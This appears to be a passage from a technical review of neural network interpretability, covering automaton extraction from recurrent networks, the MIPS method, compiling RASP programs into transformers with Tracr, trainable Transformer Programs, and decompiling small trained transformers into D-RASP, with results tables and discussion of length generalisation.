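The most interesting results came from the three networks in the table below, which had 100% accuracy on 20,000 to 40,000 training strings and on another 2,000 test strings. For each one, the extraction found strings that the network wrongly accepts. It ran for 400 seconds per network without producing a final automaton.

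| Intended language | A string the network wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11 | 118 |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | [S, | 441 |

For the digits, L* proposed exactly the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. The equivalence check then searched for another 85 seconds and found aca11, a string that the network and this automaton classify differently, so the network had not learned exactly the intended rule. On the email network, checking random strings for 400 seconds instead of using the abstraction found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

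The last automata for digits and JSON lists matched their networks on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random strings at every length tested. But the one for emails performed close to chance on the training set, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what that network does.

They also tried balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. L* proposed automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Counterexamples found using the abstraction took L* to depth 8 on both networks tested, while those found by trying random strings took it to depth 2 or 3. On one network, the abstraction-based search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings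 correctly.

### Kolen's objection

These methods assume that a network's vectors fall into groups whose members behave alike. Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that such groups can be an artefact of how someone divides and observes the state space. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs, and vectors that are close together may not meet this condition.

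Kolen's first example is a network with three units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. Kolen started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some points produced A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. In a network like this, even a very small cell contains points that later separate under the same inputs, so when an automaton is extracted from the network, its next state appears random.

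The second example is a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's, each followed by a run of l's of almost the same length. Kolen combines the records of many points with different speeds into one language. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to remember how many r's there were. The language belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a still more complex class, although the points move in the same way.

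The circle example is less of a problem for networks that accept or reject strings, because the boundary between accepting and rejecting is part of the trained network. But the observer still chooses the cells, which is why the parity network gave different automata for q = 2 and q = 20. L* depends less on this choice because it uses cells only to look for counterexamples. It distinguishes states by how the network responds to different endings, which is Kolen's criterion applied to a finite number of endings.

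*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) gave the main theoretical reply by proving that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation, its state space must be organised like the smallest automaton for that computation. The groups are then really present in the network. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired the proof of a related result, that networks with noise in their states can reliably perform only finite-state computations. Neither theorem shows whether a particular trained network performs a finite-state computation. The parity network appears to perform one on every string of up to seven symbols.

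Other researchers changed the networks to give them discrete states. Das and Mozer built the clustering into training, assuming that the network's vector is one of a finite set of states plus noise. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, kept ordinary networks but based the states on how the network behaves, ignoring its weights. Kolen accepts that extraction is useful for designing an automaton if the network is then thrown away, since the network's actual dynamics may no longer matter.

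More recent evidence shows that ordinary training can produce true finite states. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a 100-unit network to track parity in all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data. They treated two strings as leading to the same state only if the network had the same vector after both. At first, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the data. Then the states began to merge. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all possible future outputs, as Kolen's definition requires. Once the number of states became finite, the network suddenly worked on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. Merging the final automaton's many redundant states left exactly the two-state parity automaton.

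This happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network fitted the training strings but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. Whether an extracted automaton is real or an artefact therefore depends on the network, so it has to be checked for each one.

### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

An automaton with thousands of states is no easier to read than a network, even if its behaviour follows a simple formula. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) goes further and turns recurrent networks into short Python programs, using a four-stage method called MIPS.

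It first looks for the smallest network that solves the task with 100% test accuracy. The search varies the length of the state vector and the width and depth of f and g.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, because one can rotate or stretch the state space and adjust the weights to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to make as many weights as possible equal to 0 or 1, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this stage, the program for adding up the last five numbers was a complicated calculation with constants such as 480 and −187, instead of one that stores the five numbers and adds them.

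Next, MIPS looks for bits or integers in the state vectors. If the vectors form clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits. It tries every way of assigning combinations to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. If the vectors lie on a regular grid, it treats them as integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

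At this point f and g are tables of bits or integers. The last stage searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

Binary addition shows the result most clearly. The network reads two binary numbers together, one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. Its state vector has two numbers, and Michaud and colleagues found that 10,000 recorded vectors formed four tight clusters. These encode two bits, the digit to output and the carry. Both depend only on how many 1s there are among the two incoming digits and the previous carry:

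| Number of 1s | Output bit | New carry bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001 in binary), the program first reads the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, adds the carried 1, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally, it reads 0 and 0 and outputs the carried 1, giving 100, or 4. This is the ripple-carry method that people use on paper, and MIPS recovered it without any examples of human code.

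Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding those that recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, was given example inputs and outputs and three attempts. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and even at the time Michaud and colleagues pointed out that language models could write much more complicated programs than any in their benchmark.

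The method failed on some tasks because noise put a few wrong integers in the tables, and no simple formula fitted them. On others, such as deciding whether 0 or 1 has appeared more often so far, the network stored information in a continuous quantity, so there were no discrete states to find. Kolen warned about this situation, though here the method visibly failed instead of returning a misleading program.

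Michaud and colleagues also translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the program. For the network, they had only test results on samples and the observation that its recorded vectors fell into four clusters. Running the network on all of the million or so pairs of ten-digit binary numbers would show whether it adds all of them correctly.

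### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends extraction to other kinds of input, output and network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks whose inputs are real numbers, so the set of possible symbols is infinite. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* deals with automata that produce an output string instead of accepting or rejecting. Like Das and Mozer, it changes the network's design and training to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a specially designed transformer. Transformers are the type of network used in today's language models, and a later section discusses them.

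da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, adapt L* to languages with nesting, such as balanced parentheses. They extract a grammar, which can describe nesting of any depth. An earlier method, VPL*, searched the internal states of a recurrent network for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine replace this search with random sampling, which needs only the network's yes/no answers and therefore also works on transformers. For the i-th equivalence query, they draw

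n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

samples, and accept the proposal if it agrees with the network on all of them. The probability of ever accepting a proposal that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the sampling distribution is then at most δ.

This guarantee is weaker than equivalence. With ε and δ both at 5%, the first query needs 74 samples. If these were random strings of eight symbols, they would include neither of the parity network's two mistakes about 56% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because two mistakes in 256 strings is an error rate below 5%.

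Da Silva and Yovine also found that VPL* queries the network only on strings whose brackets match, and assumes that the network rejects all others. They applied it to a transformer trained on balanced parentheses and got a two-rule grammar that describes the language perfectly. When they let the learner query unbalanced strings as well, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. Those queries weren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for unbalanced strings in general, but each accepted string shows that the network had not learned the language the grammar describes.

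## How is a program compiled into a transformer, and what does that show?

Compilation starts with a program and produces transformer weights that carry it out, the reverse of the extraction methods described so far. Because researchers already know how the compiled networks work, they can use them to test extraction methods. Compilation also inspired a way of restricting transformers during training so that they can be converted directly into code.

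### Selecting and averaging

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes all the symbols together and keeps a separate vector for each position, which at first encodes the symbol and its place in the string. Each layer changes these vectors in two steps. First, for each position, attention scores the positions in the string, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information stored at those positions. A layer can have several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. Second, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vectors, which are together called the residual stream, so later layers can use those results.

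Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, turned these steps into a small programming language called RASP. It has three basic operations:

- **select** compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. This corresponds to the attention scores.
- **aggregate** gives each position the average of the values at the positions it has selected. This corresponds to the averaging in attention.
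- **Elementwise operations** calculate a new value at each position from the values already there, as the feedforward network does.

A fourth operation, selector_width, counts how many positions each position has selected. With it, a program that counts how often each symbol occurs takes two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

Counting takes a trick, because attention can only average. The trick is to put a marker at the start of the string and have every position select it as well. The marker has the value 1 and all other positions have the value 0. A position that selects w symbols and the marker therefore receives the average x = 1/(1 + w), and an elementwise step recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. On the string "hello", the values are:

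| Symbol | Symbols selected | Average x | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | o | 1/2 | 1 |

This program needs one layer with one head. Any RASP program gives a transformer size that should be enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues tested this by training ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best of four attempts was more than 99.5% accurate on seven tasks and 96% accurate on the eighth, which was to list symbols from most to least frequent.

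On the counting task, the trained network's attention closely resembled the program's. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer did about as well. They seem to have counted how often each symbol occurred and worked out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible when the alphabet is small. Even if a program is correct for a task, a trained network may therefore use a different one.

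### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues did not calculate the actual weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. It has six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations. For the counting program, this runs from the tokens to "same" to "count".
2. List the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum length in advance.
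3. Build a component for each operation separately. A select and its aggregate become an attention head, and an elementwise operation becomes a feedforward network, which often works as a lookup table.
4. Assign the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Reserve part of the residual stream for each variable. A category gets one dimension for each possible value, and a number gets a single dimension.
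6. Write out the weight matrices.

Tracr implements selection only approximately, because attention in a real transformer never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. To make the weights of unselected positions tiny, Tracr multiplies the scores by 100. If a selected position has a score of 1 and an unselected one has 0, the unselected position's weight is then e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times the selected position's.

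Compilation avoids the difficulty with proofs described in the first section. If the compiler is correct, anything proved about the program also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors, on inputs within the chosen alphabet and length. But this works only for compiled networks, and the programs have to be simple. RASP can't express the probabilities that language models produce, and Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model. RASP also has no loops that depend on the input. ALTA, a language and compiler from 2024, adds them with transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly.

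### Networks with a known answer

A program extracted from a compiled network can be checked against the network's source code, whereas a trained network usually has no known correct program to compare with. Lindner and colleagues mention that Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way to evaluate a method for finding which parts of a transformer produce a given behaviour. Writing enough programs for such tests by hand is slow, so *TracrBench* uses language models to help generate them.

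Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show why this is useful. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks from each program, with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. All six programs solve the same task, so comparing outputs would reveal little about which program a network runs.

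Their own method compares the networks' internal vectors and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to tell two sets of networks apart. Networks made from the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They could check that these scores made sense only because they knew the source code.

Success on compiled networks is weak evidence that a method works on trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, and every variable has its own labelled place in the residual stream, so one can often see what the network does just by looking at it. Trained networks pack information much more densely. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar. They also note that a good method might fail on compiled networks because it relies on features that only trained networks have.

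"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training one matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. A network that calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x's could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. The original had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training changed how the network worked, so its source code no longer described it exactly.

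### Learning to read weights

A compiler can produce any number of matching pairs of programs and weights. Two projects used such pairs to train a network to read a transformer's weights and write its program.

In the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) generated random RASP programs of up to 15 lines and tried this on three kinds of network. The first came straight from Tracr, the second had a compressed residual stream, and Baker trained every weight of the third from scratch to imitate a compiled network layer by layer.

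| Networks to read | Number of programs | Parts of the program recovered | Whole programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Trained to imitate compiled ones | 71,000 | 60% | 0% |

The smaller datasets may explain some of the decline. Elementwise operations were the hardest to recover, because Tracr often merges several of them into one layer. The 60% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction was more than half right for 89% of these networks but more than 90% right for only 0.2%. The second network may therefore have mainly learned what a typical program looks like.

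Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better on networks straight from Tracr. They used shorter programs, of 5 to 12 lines, and their decompiler wrote each part of the program with the earlier parts in view. On 1,000 new networks, it recovered 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. (Their abstract gives a figure of more than 30% for exact recovery, but this comes from a test in which the decompiler saw the correct beginning of the program at each step.)

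The 73% may partly reflect how simple random programs are. In a sample of 10,000, Thurnherr and Riesen found that about 60% gave the same outputs as another program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had the same code as another. A decompiler can therefore find an equivalent program fairly often by outputting a common one. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile.

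A learned decompiler isn't really necessary for compiled networks alone. Baker points out that one could write an ordinary program to reverse Tracr, since its layout is known. Researchers train a decompiler in the hope that it will also work on trained networks, but Baker's third experiment, the closest test of this, recovered no whole programs. The next section describes a different approach to ordinarily trained transformers, from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026).

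### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the need for decompilation by training only transformers that correspond to a program, which they call Transformer Programs. As in Tracr, every variable has its own place in the residual stream. Some heads use three variables. For each value of the first, the head selects exactly one value of the second, then copies the third from the nearest position that has the selected value. Other heads count matches instead of copying, and the feedforward networks are lookup tables.

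Even a small head, with two variables to choose from and ten possible values for each, has 2³ × 10¹⁰, or 80 billion, possible settings. Training normally makes small adjustments, which is impossible with all-or-nothing choices, so Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each option. At first, a head uses a blend of the options, and the blend gets closer to a single choice as training goes on. At the end, they keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the result to Python.

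In one of their examples, the task is to continue a sequence such as a3b1a with the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 3. In the resulting program, the first head copies the previous symbol to each position. The second head attends to a position where the copied symbol is an a, and retrieves the 3 there.

The code is less general than this description. It lists the cases one by one (from position 2 look at position 1, from position 3 look at position 2, and so on) and doesn't contain the rule "look at the previous position". *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that Transformer Programs are not designed to work for inputs of arbitrary size.

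### What the restrictions cost

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on algorithmic tasks such as sorting, and on two language tasks, classifying texts and finding names in them. They report that the programs performed as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested this kind of network on nine algorithmic tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was right. Weiss and colleagues' results for ordinary transformers allow a rough comparison on seven of the tasks.

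| Task | Ordinary transformer: accuracy | Transformer Program: symbols right | Transformer Program: whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets, one kind | 99.67% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two kinds | 99.85% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 99.58% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
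| Rank symbols by frequency | 95.99% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add numbers | – | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Add numbers, with hints | – | 91.52% | 39.66% |

The restrictions seem to hurt performance only a little on the easier tasks but a lot on ranking. The two studies used different inputs and network sizes, so the exact differences mean little. The Transformer Programs also had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues selected them from 240 training runs per task, while Weiss and colleagues took the best of four.

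Some of the loss occurs when the blended choices become definite. Partway through training on addition, one network with blended choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got all the answer digits right only 14.2% of the time. The printed code corresponds to the network after this step, so proofs about the code don't necessarily hold for the more accurate network before it.

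Choosing better training examples reliably helped, but larger networks and changes to the training procedure proposed in 2024 and 2025 did not. Lee and colleagues' final versions got 76.3% of whole answers right on addition and 84.2% on addition with hints.

### Checking and reading the code

A program with a perfect test score could still be wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs got every test example right, but a logic solver found a counterexample: the program failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counted the seven copies correctly but could only output numbers from one to six, because no training example had required a seven.

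Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. It was wrong on 42 of them, all with one symbol appearing six or seven times. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from this set would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After adding training examples with larger counts, they trained five new networks, and all five were right on every input. This shows that the networks themselves are correct, but only on inputs of up to seven symbols. Exhaustive testing didn't require readable code, which was useful mainly for finding out what had gone wrong.

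On harder tasks, even the printed code can be difficult to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the ranking program should have returned 4, 3, 1, but returned 4, 4, 1. It counted the four 4s correctly but went wrong in the last step, which chooses each answer by adding up weighted scores. For second place, 3 led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80 until the count of 4s lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45.

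This last step is a sum with real-valued weights, the same kind of calculation that makes ordinary networks hard to read. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes through it, but could not work out the program's overall method for ranking.

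## Can an ordinary trained transformer be decompiled?

Some small transformers that do one simple task well can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained transformers with standard methods and turned many of them into short programs in a dialect of RASP. As far as they know, they were the first to do this with transformers that had no special design. The networks follow the layout of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but have only one to four layers. Each learned a single task from inputs of up to 50 symbols.

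The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, which is often enormous. It then shortens the program while checking that the program still gives the same answers as the network.

### Rewriting the weights

The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. It has the same basic operations as RASP, but `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights exactly as attention does.

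The translation works because a transformer's vectors are sums. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where tᵢ identifies the symbol, pᵢ identifies the position, and E and P are learned matrices. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their vectors together with another learned matrix, M, in between. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ

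Each term becomes one select line. The matrices in brackets are tables whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions. EᵀME, for example, lists how strongly each symbol attends to every other symbol. The network's vectors may contain 256 numbers with no individual meaning, but these do not appear in the program.

The head's output also splits into two parts, a weighted average of the symbols and a weighted average of the positions. These become new variables, which the next layer combines with all the earlier ones, so the program grows exponentially with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, the heads add four averaged copies of every variable that enters the layer. The feedforward network then doubles the total if the method gives it a separate output for each input. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and then 2,000 after three layers.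 Each head in the fourth layer needs a select line for every pair of those 2,000 variables, which is four million lines. The full translation has 56 lines for a network with one such layer and 16,201,616 for one with four.

Layer normalisation prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation with negligible effect, although their proof that the program and the network are equivalent requires the replacement to have no effect. In practice, they train the constants to keep the outputs close to the original ones. The program is then an exact translation of a slightly altered network, and only tests support its match to the original network.

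### Shortening the program

To find the lines that matter, the method uses ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes in its output. Here, a learned constant replaces the part, so that it no longer carries any information about the input. Every connection gets a gate that can switch it off, and training sets all the gates together to minimise

(difference from the original outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept)

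A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program that matches the network well enough. They prune in stages, starting with connections between whole heads and feedforward networks, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. The four-layer and one-layer networks both find the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning reduced each program to three lines. The one-layer network's program originally had 56.

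The remaining lines still contain tables of learned numbers. The method tries to replace each table with a primitive, a named pattern such as "the same symbol" or "the position just before". Feedforward networks have their own primitives, including one that turns a mixture into its largest component. These replacements succeeded for 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the feedforward operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs.

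### Copying a string

One network with two layers learned to copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice. This is its program, with clearer variable names and without the special cases for the markers at the start, middle and end:

```
1. before  = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
2. prev    = aggregate(before, token)
3. match   = select(q=token, k=prev, k == q)
4. next    = aggregate(match, token)
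5. scores  = project(next)
6. default = bias towards the end marker
7. output  = softmax(scores + default)
```

In each select, q belongs to the position that is looking for information and k to the position it may take information from. Lines 1 and 2 store the previous symbol at every position. Lines 3 and 4 find the position where that stored symbol equals the current symbol, and fetch the symbol there. On the input 1 3 4 2, followed by a separator, the program does this:

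| Current symbol | Position it selects | Symbol it fetches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the one after the start marker | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | the one after 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | the one after 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | the one after 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | the one after 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row, the separator does not favor any output, so the default in line 6 determines the output. The symbols must be unique because repeats can make the result ambiguous. On the input 1 3 1 4, two positions come after a 1, so line 4 would return an equal mixture of 3 and 4.

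Interpretability researchers call this pattern an induction head. It is the same two-step lookup as in Friedman and colleagues' example in the previous section, but their printed code listed the positions one by one, whereas line 1 here contains the general rule. The program matches its network on 94% of test inputs.

A second example shows that a program can be short without being fully readable. One network learned which symbols may come next in a string of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. Its program has four lines. The first averages all the symbols so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The second applies a feedforward operation to the three shares, and the last two turn its result into the output. From sample inputs and outputs, Huang and colleagues inferred that another opening bracket is allowed when

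(share of opening brackets) − (share of closing brackets) < 4 × (share of the start marker)

The start marker occurs once, so this is equivalent to requiring a current depth below four. After four opening brackets, the shares are 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The two sides are then equal, so a fifth opening bracket is forbidden. But no primitive matched the feedforward operation, so the program still contains a small neural network. A proof about the program would have to account for that network, because the inequality only summarises the network's behaviour on samples.

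### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of sampled inputs of up to 150 symbols. To match on an input, the two had to agree at every position scored in training. (A later section discusses what a 90% match shows.) For each task, they picked the network that did best on inputs longer than those in training. They counted it as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols.

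| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Architecture does not explain which networks could be decompiled. Two networks trained to count from one number to another had the same width and number of layers and heads, but were trained with different learning rates. Both were always right on inputs of up to 50 symbols. One was right on 94.8% of the longest inputs and could be decompiled, while the other got all of them wrong and decompilation failed.

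The 90% threshold applies before the method substitutes primitives, and this substitution sometimes makes a program less faithful. Of the 22 programs Huang and colleagues print, two fall below the threshold, at 80% and 86%. In both cases, a different network trained on the same task gave a program above 90%.

They also retrained one architecture for each of the eight algorithmic tasks ten times, changing only the random seed:

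| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
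| Copying backwards, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The link between generalising and decompiling is weaker here. At least three networks could be decompiled although they did not generalise, and at least three generalised but could not be decompiled.

The program extracted from a network can also change while the network's performance stays the same. Huang and colleagues decompiled one of the networks for copying without repeated pairs at training step 3,300 and again at the end of training. The network was right on at least 99.7% of the longest inputs both times. The earlier program compares the last two symbols separately and adds the results, while the later one treats every combination of three symbols as a single item. Anyone relying on an extracted program would therefore have to extract it again after any further training.

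### Circuits and programs

Most research on the internal workings of transformers looks for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's heads, feedforward networks and connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. The pruning in Huang and colleagues' method comes from this research. A circuit shows which components matter, but not what each one computes. It also usually applies only to inputs of one length and form.

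In the copying task, the symbol to fetch could be anywhere in the input, so a circuit that distinguishes positions needs a connection from every position to the output, and a longer input needs more connections. The program covers all these connections with the single select in line 3, which applies to strings of any length. It also omits which layer or head performs the operation. This explains why the seven different pruned networks in the first row of the table above turned out to be the same program.

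### Short programs and longer inputs

Earlier work had given Huang and colleagues a reason to expect that generalising networks would be easier to decompile. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer could do the task at every length.
- A simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, describes how.
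- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on inputs like those in training.

In one experiment, a network that had learned to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers also counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

The conjecture predicts which tasks transformers will learn to generalise on. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large network with random initial weights would tend to mix many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues did not claim that the trained networks contain the programs, but the decompiled programs are the most direct evidence so far that some do. The decompiled copying program, for example, is the one that Zhou and colleagues had proposed.

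Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their theorem concerns a series of transformers, one for each maximum input length n. Each is chosen from the transformers that are correct on inputs of up to n/2 symbols, and must come close to minimising a penalty on its size, its weights and its attention between distant positions. If the task meets certain conditions, then from some n onwards every transformer in the series is also correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. Tasks that can be written in C-RASP, another relative of RASP, meet these conditions. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that have some property and compare weighted sums of these counts. They can tell whether a string has more 0s than 1s, for example, but not whether the number of 1s is even.

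Ordinary training does not search for the transformer with the smallest penalty, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but experiments have mostly agreed with the theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed highly accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages that C-RASP can express, while their accuracy fell steadily for other languages.

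The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. Its example is the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's in total. C-RASP can express this language for any fixed k by listing the permitted counts, so transformers should generalise, but they don't when k = 50.

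Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the training set for limited parity would have to be impractically large. They prove that for certain C-RASP programs, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size. The program for limited parity grows roughly in proportion to k or a power of k, so its bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k a's only has to store the number k, which takes few digits, so its bound is much lower. Transformers did generalise much better on this task. But these are upper bounds, so they do not prove that limited parity needs so many examples.

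### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues think their failures to decompile some networks reveal something about transformers. They argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, and that no short program for it exists. Some of their evidence supports this. When they left layer normalisation unchanged and only pruned connections, most of the networks they had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match. Layer normalisation's lack of a linear form was therefore not the only obstacle.

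In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on longer ones, and tried to match them only on the shorter inputs. Three of the networks could then be decompiled, and these seem to compute something fairly simple on inputs of that length. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still reduced the match to almost zero.

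The results on formal languages are harder to reconcile with this reading. Decompilation failed for eight of the 17 languages, and in five of those the network had been right on every test input of up to 150 symbols. One of the five languages was brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and 12, and another was strings without three 0s in a row. Both tasks have obvious short programs. Either these networks do something more complicated, or they use layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP cannot express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program for this reason, but consider it uncommon. Across both types of task, the method failed on five of the 22 tasks where the network generalised.

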